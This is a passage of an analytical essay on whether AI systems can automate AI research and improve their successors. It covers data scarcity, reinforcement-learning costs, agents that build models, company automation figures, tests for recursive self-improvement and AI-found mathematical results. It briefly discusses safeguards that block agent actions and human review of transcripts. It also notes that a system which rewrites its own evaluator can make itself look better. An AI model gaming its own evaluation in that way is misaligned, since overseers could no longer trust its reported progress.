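According to Reed, practice data does not exist for most work. The internet contains plenty of writing about running a company or negotiating, but hardly any record of the steps that led to success. Training on such writing is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed notes that there is no equivalent of GitHub, the main public store of software, for tasks such as closing a round of startup funding.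 Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples.

Reed gives two reasons why simulations cannot fill the gap. First, a model cannot tell whether it is improving at a job it does not yet understand. Even in programming, Reed reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept. Second, some of the information does not exist in advance, a point Reed attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a new restaurant or drone is any good depends on how customers, soldiers or competitors respond. They reveal this only when they meet the real thing, so a simulator would have to invent their preferences.

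With continual learning, models could be deployed with little knowledge and learn very quickly in use. But Reed argues that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best. The missing skills would therefore come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and money. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and recording the workers, but that would also be slow and expensive.

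Board games are a weak example for this argument, although Reed uses them repeatedly. Claude was not very good at Dominion, a card game, despite all the strategy advice online. But programmers can write a Dominion simulator and let copies of a model play thousands of games, so Claude's weak play shows only that it hadn't had enough practice. Models can get similar practice wherever physics, a fixed set of rules or a cheap experiment decides the outcome. Reed's second reason is much stronger for sales, politics and management, where success depends on what other people want and know.

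Rubrics weaken the first reason. A rubric breaks a judgement into specific criteria that a model can mark one by one, such as whether a financial report states its assumptions or a treatment plan accounts for the patient's other drugs. Nineteen of the tasks in *EdgeBench* are professional jobs in fields such as finance, education, healthcare and law, each about three days' work for someone with at least three years of experience. Many use rubrics and several rounds of criticism, much like a client's review. Average scores on these jobs rose over 12 hours along the same kind of curve as scores on programming and mathematics.

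But experts helped create these tasks, and EdgeBench did not measure whether real clients would have accepted the improved work. The gap Reed describes for SWE-bench could be wider for a legal opinion than for a software repair. A rubric also records what people thought mattered when they wrote it, so it cannot include preferences people haven't formed yet.

Another reply is that practice in some subjects may be enough for the rest. A reader of Reed's essay pointed out that a model's ability to generalise can improve suddenly after long training, as the Manufactoria experiment also suggests for a single skill. Enough self-made data, or real data from industries where AI is easy to use, might take models past such a threshold for general ability, though the reader admitted that nobody knows where that threshold is. The evidence so far is too uneven to count on this kind of transfer. For example,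 practice on SPADE's games helped a model far more on some tests than on others.

Nesov's process depends less on these replies than a sudden takeoff would. Reed makes an exception for programming and some other work in which an AI company is its own customer. Much of AI research is work of this kind, because the company can see whether a new training method works by trying it. For other fields, Nesov already describes models that record their failures on the job and turn them into tasks, which would provide the information Reed considers necessary. Reed's argument would then imply another delay, because a model may have to wait months to learn that its restaurant has failed before it can turn the failure into a useful task.

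### What more computing buys

Companies can pay for more practice, but each improvement on the same test tends to cost more than the last. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated how quickly the cost rises, using OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. A 10,000-fold increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning had raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 26 to 88 per cent. Letting a model think 100 times as long often gave a similar gain.

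The charts look more regular when the scores are converted to odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 26 per cent gives odds of 0.35, and 88 per cent gives 7.3, which is about 21 times as high. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore roughly doubled the odds of solving a problem.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value while it made up a small part of the cost of training. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two by July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains available at low cost were nearly exhausted, and that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much computing for reinforcement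 learning.

Models nevertheless improved greatly in 2026, enough to solve open problems in mathematics. The estimate covers only more of the same training, so this progress does not refute it. Companies probably also found better starting models, tasks or training methods. The estimate relies mainly on one company's charts, whose computing axis had no numbers, and on a competition with little room for improvement above 88 per cent.

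*EdgeBench* contains a more precise law about a different kind of learning. It measures how models improve while they work on a task, with their weights unchanged. Five models each spent 12 hours on every task, three times over, using feedback to revise their work. Averaged over the 134 tasks, the best score reached by time t closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the model would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β determines how steeply the score rises. ByteDance's researchers call the curve log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

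They explain the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. Let x be the share already achieved and u the logarithm of time. If every achievement helps equally with every other, progress is fastest when many are done and many remain:

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

The solution is the curve above, with S = S_max · x. This account is plausible, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points, and the next three curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. Individual tasks also have long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, which look nothing like the average.

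The formula helps in comparing the two kinds of learning, because it can be rearranged as

S / (S_max − S) = (t / t_mid)^β

If S_max is 100 per cent, the left side is the odds of success. Ord's figures fit the same equation if computing replaces time and β is about 0.33, but they are only two points, which cannot establish a curve. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum multiplies the odds by 81. This takes 81 times as much time or computing if β is 1, 6,561 times as much if β is 0.5, and more than half a million times as much if β is 0.33.

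Those multiples apply to a single model's curve, and a new generation starts on a better curve. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of learning during a task doubled about every three months, a rate that would make it 16 times as fast after a year. If better training tasks contribute to that improvement, automating their creation could bring larger gains than running the old tasks for longer. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the past gains in ability per unit of computing to better data rather than better algorithms. Reed uses this to argue against a rapid takeoff, but it is encouraging for a process that mainly produces better data.

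More efficient reinforcement learning also helps, though the known improvements are modest compared with these multiples. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found that the most important changes to a model's weights follow a nearly straight line during training. Training for a short time and then extrapolating to the final weights was up to 2.5 times as fast as full training and kept more than 96 per cent of the performance. At Ord's rate, 2.5 times as much computing would raise the odds of success by about a third.

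High costs on a single benchmark matter less if a company spends its computing on new skills. Nesov assumes 20,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens. A small model needed 350,000 attempts for one family of Manufactoria puzzles, which would cost $70,000 under those assumptions. The $3 billion in his estimate would pay for about 43,000 such skills. If each attempt took a million tokens, as long research jobs may require, one skill would cost $3.5 million and the same budget would pay for about 860.

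## How much of building a model AI already does

Besides making tasks, environments and graders, building a model involves gathering and filtering data, writing the training code, running the jobs and fixing them when they fail, evaluating the result, and choosing what to try next. Nesov's process needs AI to do all of this. By late 2026, an AI agent could do nearly all of these steps for a small model. At the leading companies, AI does a large share of the work, but people still decide what to work on.

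### Eight generations of a map-making model

In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the whole job of building models that interpret satellite images. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to build a model that classifies every point in an image as one of eight kinds of land cover, such as water or bare land. It received six labelled images out of a training set of 2,700, another 4,194 images without labels, some general-purpose image networks, four processors and 12 hours. It had no internet access or human help. A sealed program tested each submitted model on 300 labelled images that the agent never saw, and returned a score.

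For each kind of land, the score is the area that both the model's map and the true map assign to that kind, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. If each map shows 100 hectares of water and they overlap on 60, the two together cover 140 hectares and the score for water is 60/140, or 43 per cent. The overall score is the average over the eight kinds.

The agent first trained a model on the six labelled images. It then had its best model label the 4,194 others and trained a new model on all of them. If the new model scored higher, it became the teacher for the next one. The instructions permitted this method but did not suggest it. The score rose every time over eight generations, from 56.7 to 61.9. Partway through, the agent wrote scripts that read the log of scores, chose the best model as teacher and started the next generation. The scripts launched, trained and tested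 the last generation on their own. On a final set of hidden images, the finished system scored 60.0, compared with 57.8 for an older standard network trained on every label.

The agent had outside information beyond its six labelled images. It submitted 342 versions for testing, and each time received that version's score on 300 labelled images, with a breakdown by kind of land. This feedback explains why training on its own labels worked for the agent, whereas the learner in Zenil and colleagues' experiment, which trained on unchecked predictions, did little better than guessing.

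Agents also fixed problems. In a task on forest height, GPT-6 Astra found that the standard image reader treated each picture's infrared data as transparency, which corrupted the colours. It also worked out that the direction of shadows carries information about height, so it avoided the usual practice of rotating and flipping training images.

Agents can try many versions of a satellite model because each one trains quickly. Across 14 runs, GPT-6 Astra typically made half of its total improvement within 0.8 hours and 90 per cent within 4.3 hours. No agent can try 342 versions of a large language model if each takes weeks to train. Zhao and colleagues also ran each agent only once per task. People had defined the goal and collected the labels that the sealed program used.

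### The division of labour inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the meantime, its employees set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

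The intern's abilities are uneven, as it can complete some jobs that take several days but still fail many much shorter ones. According to November figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

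The weakness in inference code counts somewhat against the idea that AI takes over whatever a program can check, since tests can check such code quite well. But Nesov expects a company to fix this kind of weakness by training the next model on suitable tasks. A lasting failure would therefore be stronger evidence against his view than the present one is.

Anthropic has tried to measure how the whole work of developing its models is divided between people and AI. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly disclose how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages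 and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

The grades follow a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but none was fully autonomous.

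The rise from 1 to 26 per cent overstates how suddenly Claude's role grew. A task counts as AI-led only once people just supervise, even if Claude's part in it has been growing for a year. People and Claude already shared much of the work, so many tasks were probably close to that threshold and could cross it within a few months. The remaining tasks may be further from it. Claude also graded its own contribution, and it may misjudge how much people did when their work left little trace in the records.

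Supervision need not slow the work much. In August, Anthropic's automatic safeguards examined over a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work each week and passes about 50 of them to people. Researchers presumably also check their own agents' work, so people review more than these 50. Still, if people approved only a few important decisions, the process could run nearly as fast as it would without them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are already advancing about twice as fast as before.

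### Why a share of code is not a share of research

AI companies also report how much of their code AI writes. That share can become very high even while people do as much research as before. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 lines of code a month, and an agent starts adding 9,000 more. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, but the researcher's output has not changed. The extra code may be useful, or it may consist of programs that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

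Lines of code also differ in how much depends on them. An agent may write 2,000 lines to compare two ways of training a model. The decision to compare them takes one sentence, but if it was a bad idea, the code and the computing power are wasted. In a second post in November, OpenAI lists the number of changed lines of code separately from research experiments and from a measure of its models' capabilities. The company had warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for coding and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

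### Evaluation and judgement

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time human testers need. On its original chart, this length doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

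Two of the new tasks are directly relevant to building models. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is a problem for Nesov's process. A model can easily run an existing evaluation, but each successor needs new ones because old tests become too easy to reveal weaknesses. If models cannot design them, people have to keep doing it. The result would be less discouraging if METR's staff seldom found a colleague's first attempt useful, since good evaluations are hard for anyone to design. The philosophical arguments matter less, because routine AI R&D rarely requires that kind of judgement.

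Measuring AI on tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests may also overestimate what it can do in a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. The gap grew between June and October.

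Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Part of it may come from his method, because he extrapolated METR's task lengths from models' scores on a general index of ability. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, so a longer task on one scale isn't necessarily harder than a shorter one on the other. But even if the gap were a third as large, a model that seems ready to do a week of research on its own would need help several times a day.

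### Training a model to choose experiments

Language models may have poor judgement because they lack practice. If so, RLVR should be able to improve it wherever the outcome of a decision can be measured. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on choosing which change to a model to try next, one of the most important decisions in AI research.

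Their system, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to propose changes to the design or training of much smaller language models. GPT-6 Astra turns each proposal into code. The small model is then trained from scratch and tested on text it has not seen. The gain from a proposal is

g = b − ℓ

where b is the prediction error of the small model with its standard recipe, and ℓ is its error after the change.

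Ordinary RLVR would be far too expensive here. Training one model of 486 million weights took about 45 processor-hours. A modest programme of reinforcement learning, with 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, would need 25,600 such runs and cost over $16 million. Lin and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gain from each proposal, using the results of 100 real experiments. They based Qwen's reward mainly on these predictions. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the true results to its context. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

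They then tested several proposers on tasks kept out of training. Some tasks involved ordinary language models, and others involved diffusion models, which fill in many words of a passage at once. Every proposal in the test led to a real training run.

| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models | Proposals that made ordinary models worse | Average gain, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% | −4.2 |
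| The same, with 300 experiments in its context | 4.0 | 41% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 experiments in its context | 6.2 | 30% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% | 7.1 |

The gains for ordinary models are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how compactly a model's predictions could encode a text. A gain of 17.1 means 1,000 bytes of text take about 17 fewer bits. The gains for diffusion models are in a different unit, so the two columns of gains are not comparable.

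Qwen scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on average, but with ordinary models its proposals were better in only 57 per cent of the test situations, and in 52 per cent when GPT-6 Sol could read the 300 experiments. Its average was higher because it won by more than it lost by, which is valuable in research, where a company can discard the failures and keep one large improvement. Qwen also had an average gain of 53.7, against 21.6 for the best alternative, on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had left out of its training.

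The results also bear on whether models learn deep skills only in training. Reading 300 experiments greatly improved the untrained Qwen but had little effect on GPT-6 Sol's average for ordinary models. Training improved Qwen much more than reading did, even though the training used fewer real experiments. This fits Nesov's view that a model can learn useful facts from its context but needs practice to become good at using them.

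GPT-6 Sol could teach Qwen to make better proposals than the ones it made itself, because recognising a good proposal is easier than inventing one. GPT-6 Sol was still a mediocre judge, in effect picking the better of two proposals 61 to 69 per cent of the time. That was accurate enough for training as long as its errors were not all in the same direction.

In a version where GPT-6 Sol kept only its first 100 results and got no new ones, the accuracy of its predictions soon fell from 72 to 37 per cent, worse than tossing a coin. For example, it expected one change to the optimiser to help NanoChat, a small open model, but the change did harm. The share of Qwen's proposals for NanoChat that contained this change rose from 30 to 79 per cent. In the version with regular real experiments, the first result corrected the mistake, and the share fell to 8 per cent.

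LM2LM makes it more likely that AI can take over choosing routine experiments. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose research directions, because an improvement to a small model shows up within hours, while a new theory of learning may take years to prove useful. A change that helps a small model may also not help a large one. Even in this favourable case, producing the data took 343 hours, about two weeks, so developing better judgement about a new kind of experiment would take time.

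### Does the improved model improve the next one better?

LM2LM did not make Qwen better at improving itself, or even at improving models of its own size. Many systems described as recursive self-improvement fall short in some such way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies, 90 of which used the term for their own system, and compared what the studies claimed with what they had tested. They distinguish five claims:

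1. The final system is better than the first one.
2. Performance rises from round to round.
3. The whole process gives similar gains when someone runs it again.
4. The later system is better at making improvements than the earlier one.
5. This ability to make improvements grows over several rounds.

The fourth claim is the distinctive one, since a process can satisfy the first three while the improver stays exactly the same. To test it, researchers can give the earlier and the later improver the same system s to work on, with the same budget B, and compare the quality Q of what they produce:

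Q(I_later(s, B)) − Q(I_earlier(s, B))

Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Each improver must start from the same system. If each works on the latest version instead, a later improver may look better because it began with a better system, or worse because the easy improvements had already been made.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 used identical starting points and equal budgets. Although 90 per cent of the self-described recursive systems had some evaluation of the final product beyond the tasks used in development, only 22 per cent of the studies ran the full process at least twice more and tested the results. These counts reflect what researchers reported in their papers. They do not show that the untested claims are false, but they do mean that a paper with "recursive self-improvement" in its title is weak evidence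 of the fourth claim.

The satellite experiment establishes the first claim, because the final model did well on hidden images. Its evidence for the second is weaker, because the score that rose in each generation was also used to select the models. It does not support the fourth, because GPT-6 Astra itself did not change over the eight generations, and the map-making model it produced cannot build anything. The scripts changed how the work proceeded, but they repeated a method the agent had already found. In a similar task about damaged buildings, the gains after the first two generations came from changes to the model's design or to what it was trained to minimise, and such scripts leave out decisions of that kind.

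LM2LM comes closer to the fourth claim because it produces an improver. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen the same situations before and after training. Each version made four proposals per situation, and the same model wrote the code for both. The trained version did better in 93 per cent of the situations involving ordinary models and in all of those involving diffusion models. This is very nearly a swap test, and Qwen clearly passed it. But GPT-6 Sol and people provided the training that made Qwen better, so Qwen did not produce its own successor. In the puzzle experiment, a trained Qwen3-4B designed better practice than its untrained version. That model did help to train itself, but it could only adjust the settings of a generator that people had built.

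Chen and colleagues also classify self-improvement by what the system changes. It may correct a single answer, make a lasting change to its weights or tools, change its improver, or change the evaluator that decides what counts as better. They cite a survey by Wang and colleagues that uses a similar five-level scale, from systems that revise their outputs to those that revise their evaluation criteria. The satellite agent mostly made lasting changes to another model. LM2LM changed the improver's weights and, by giving GPT-6 Sol new results, also changed the evaluator. Changing the evaluator isn't necessarily progress, because a system that can rewrite its own standard of success can easily make itself look better. LM2LM avoided this only because the new results came from real training runs.

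Anthropic's automation scale measures only how much people take part in building a model, not whether each generation builds the next one better than the generation before it would have.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of agents suggests a test a company could run. They gave five agents the same six labelled images, starting model and processors, and 12 hours each. The resulting models scored 39.5 for Qwen3.8-27B, 51.9 for the larger Qwen3.8-Max, 55.5 for Kimi K3, 56.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Stronger models therefore seem to be better at building models, although one run each is too few to trust the smaller differences. A company could similarly have each of its successive models build a small language model under the same conditions. A swap test at full size would require two complete training runs, one led by the old model and one by the new. If the new model did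 better, the company would still have to work out how much of its advantage came from the old model's work and how much from the people who helped build it.

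## Thinking speed and learning speed

Full-size training runs make such a test slow and expensive, and Nesov argues that they also delay research itself. He estimates that models think roughly 200 times faster than people. This is a serial speedup, meaning the speedup of a single chain of reasoning, and it excludes any gain from running many copies at once. At that rate, a model would do a person's working year of 2,000 hours in 10 hours.

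The figure is misleading for a project that needs deep skills the model lacks. A model that thinks faster will sooner reach the point where it needs those skills, but its speed does not shorten the wait for a successor that has them.

### A formula for the speedup

Suppose a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and each step needs a new deep skill that nobody could have practised before finishing the previous one. For each step, L_h is the time a person takes to learn the skill, and W_h is the time the person then spends working with it. L_m is the time until a model has the skill, and s is how many times as fast the model works. Then

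speedup = (L_h + W_h) / (L_m + W_h/s)

Suppose a project has six steps, each of which takes a person 6 months of learning and 6 months of work, for a total of six years. With s = 200, the model does the work of each step in about a day. If a model generation takes 12 months, the project still takes about six years, a speedup of 1. With 4-month generations, the project takes two years, a speedup of 3, and with 1-month generations it takes about six months, a speedup of 12.

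These inputs are invented for illustration, but they show which quantities matter. If only a fraction q of the steps needs a new generation, L_m in the formula becomes q·L_m, and the result changes a great deal:

| Change to the case with a 4-month generation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| The model thinks 2,000 times as fast | 3.0 |
| People need only 1 month to learn each skill and 1 to use it | 0.5 |
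| Each step also needs a month of experiments, for people and models alike | 2.6 |
| Only one step in six needs a new generation | 17 |
| No step needs a new generation | 400 |
| No step needs a new generation, but each needs a month of experiments | 13 |

The speedup can reach 400, twice the thinking speed, because the person in the example spends half the time learning things the model already knows. It can also fall below 1, as Nesov expects for some kinds of research.

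More copies of the model do not shorten the wait unless they can practise for later steps ahead of time. If each step could lead to any of 20 new skills, preparing for every possibility over the next three steps would mean practising about 8,400 skills. A company could afford that if each skill cost as little as a family of Manufactoria puzzles, but it can write tasks only for skills that someone can already describe.

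### How long a generation takes

The wait L_m begins when someone notices that a skill is missing and ends when a model that has it starts work. Release dates do not measure this wait. A company with several models in preparation can release one every two weeks even if each takes four months to make. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol within weeks. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published on 6 October, describes results from an internal model that the company had not yet released. OpenAI's researchers can therefore use a new skill before customers can, so their wait is shorter than release dates suggest.

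AI companies seldom publish how long a model takes to make. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote that pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months of continuous use of large data centres. They described post-training as much shorter, but growing in length and importance. Including post-training and tests, a model generation with new pretraining might take four months to a year.

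Further reinforcement learning on an existing base is quicker. Verma's typical run for a 32-billion-weight model lasts two weeks. If making the tasks and testing a much larger model bring the total to between one and three months, the speedup in the example is between 4 and 12. This shorter wait is often the relevant one, because a finished model can still learn a deep skill, as Qwen3-4B did with Manufactoria. But learning a skill that the model never shows even once during practice may require a better base model.

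Long tasks can also make training take longer. A model can make thousands of attempts at once, but each update to its weights builds on the previous one. Learning Manufactoria took about 550 updates. If every attempt had lasted three hours, 550 rounds would have taken 69 days, however many processors were available. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

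Oxford AIGI quotes the writer Steve Newman on an extreme case, in which a model practises on month-long projects and gets one bit of feedback from each. The time this takes depends on what fills the month. If the model has to wait for suppliers and customers, 550 projects in a row take 46 years. If the month consists of 160 hours of reasoning, a model that thinks 200 times as fast finishes each project in 48 minutes and all 550 in 18 days. Faster thinking therefore speeds up learning wherever practice consists mostly of thinking, and Nesov's comparison separates the two too sharply.

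### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

L_m also might not stay fixed. Automated researchers would work partly on better training methods, and a more efficient method can produce the same model in less time. Eth and Davidson consider this in their study of a software intelligence explosion, in which better software makes AI progress ever faster while hardware stays constant. In their example, a training run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model.

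If each run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, and the first takes T, the total time for any number of runs stays below

T / (1 − k)

With T = 2 months, this limit is 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They cite Davidson's estimate that the need for training would make the time from automated AI research to superhuman AI about one to three times as long.

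The infinite series is an idealisation, since no company can finish a thousand training runs in a week. But shorter runs would help even over six steps. If the first generation takes 4 months and each later one takes 0.75 times as long as the one before, the project takes 13.3 months instead of 24.2, and the speedup rises from 3 to 5.4. If 2 of the 4 months go to work that does not get faster, such as testing the model in real use, the speedup is 3.8.

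Companies also choose how long to train. A longer run gives a better model from the same hardware but delivers it later. Eth and Davidson expect companies to prefer shorter runs once progress is so fast that a model soon becomes outdated. They also note that better prompts and better software around the model can improve a system without long training. These can make existing skills more useful, but Nesov thinks they cannot add a deep skill.

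His argument still holds if runs get shorter, as long as the methods that shorten them are hard to find. If every large gain in efficiency needed several new deep skills, k would stay close to 1. However, Lin and colleagues' system found useful changes to small models after only 200 real experiments, and that kind of search looks routine. Companies might still use the gains to train larger models, and so far they have had little reason to do anything else.

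### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The number of steps that need new skills matters more than any of this, and mathematics is the best place to look for such steps. Nesov's example of a deep skill is fluency in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and models now solve the kind of problem that until recently took people years.

The change was fast. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists (*Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI, 2026). *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of a second set of ten in June. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of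 special cases.

One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game has a list of variables, each with k possible values, and a list of rules. Each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for either one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the rules from games in which every choice breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find answers even slightly better than those standard methods give.

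Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing down a value that lets a few random checks reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the day of its release. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), published in *The Mathocalypse*, she described "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. It was neither the long code nor the short code, the two earlier codes she mentioned, and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. The paper came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean.

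This looks like an invention that should have required new skills. Specialists were still making progress of their own, but the new code came from the model. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof in September.

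Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT is an even clearer case, because Anthropic disclosed more about how the model found it. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of n, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis it could never grow more slowly than n. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would violate the hypothesis. For n = 10,000, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every choice.

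Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A person thinking at one token per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about two years to think that many tokens. A single chain of reasoning at 200 tokens per second would take 19 hours.

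### Did the models learn anything along the way?

The models almost certainly made these inventions with fixed weights. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts ran equally long, including them raises the total to about 32 hours per result. The hardest proofs may have taken far more than the average, but no new generation of models was introduced between their steps.

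Fixed weights do not prevent a model from learning from context. A search of 14 million tokens is probably too long to fit in a model's context at once, so Claude must have either carried intermediate results forward in notes or summaries or made many separate attempts. If it used notes or summaries, it built later steps on ideas that did not exist when its training ended, and it had to use those ideas well enough to complete an algorithm, not just quote them.

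But a new idea does not always require a new deep skill. A mathematician may invent a construction in an afternoon using skills that took 20 years to acquire, and a model may do the same with skills from training. Claude's paper cites 92 works on subjects as far apart as counting problems, networks of tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers) and octonions (numbers with eight components). Few people know all of these subjects well. In May, OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points also used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

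Such combinations are consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a small model could combine skills it had practised only separately. They also explain the size of the advantage over people. A person may need years to learn a second field before connecting it to the first, so L_h is large, while a model already trained on both can start immediately.

The dates of the results are consistent with Nesov's view that new skills arrive with new models. OpenAI tests its models on open problems during development. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company found the Erdős counterexample while evaluating an unreleased model. In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently of Claude and at about the same time. Both companies' models may have just become good enough to do this, although recent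 human papers could also have made the result easier to find.

More than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems remained unsolved. Some may need skills that the model lacked, and others may only need more time. OpenAI could test this by giving the old model ten times as long on the unsolved problems and its successor only the original time. If the successor solved many problems that the old model still could not, training would be the more likely bottleneck.

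Premise 5 is nevertheless false as a general claim about research, because some of the most difficult problems in mathematics and computer science needed no new generation between the first step and the last. The weaker claim that some research has steps that need a new generation still holds, but the speedup then depends heavily on how many of these steps there are. In the table, with a 4-month generation, going from six to one raises the speedup from 3 to 17.

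### Whether mathematics is a special case

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, which helps a model both in training and while it works. A proof checker partly makes up for unreliability in a long chain of reasoning, because it rejects a bad step before the model builds on it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions closely tied to prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, and nobody could rely on an argument of that length without checking it.

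That proof is weaker evidence about what models can do alone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes it as the work of a mathematician with help from AI, and he may have supplied important ideas.

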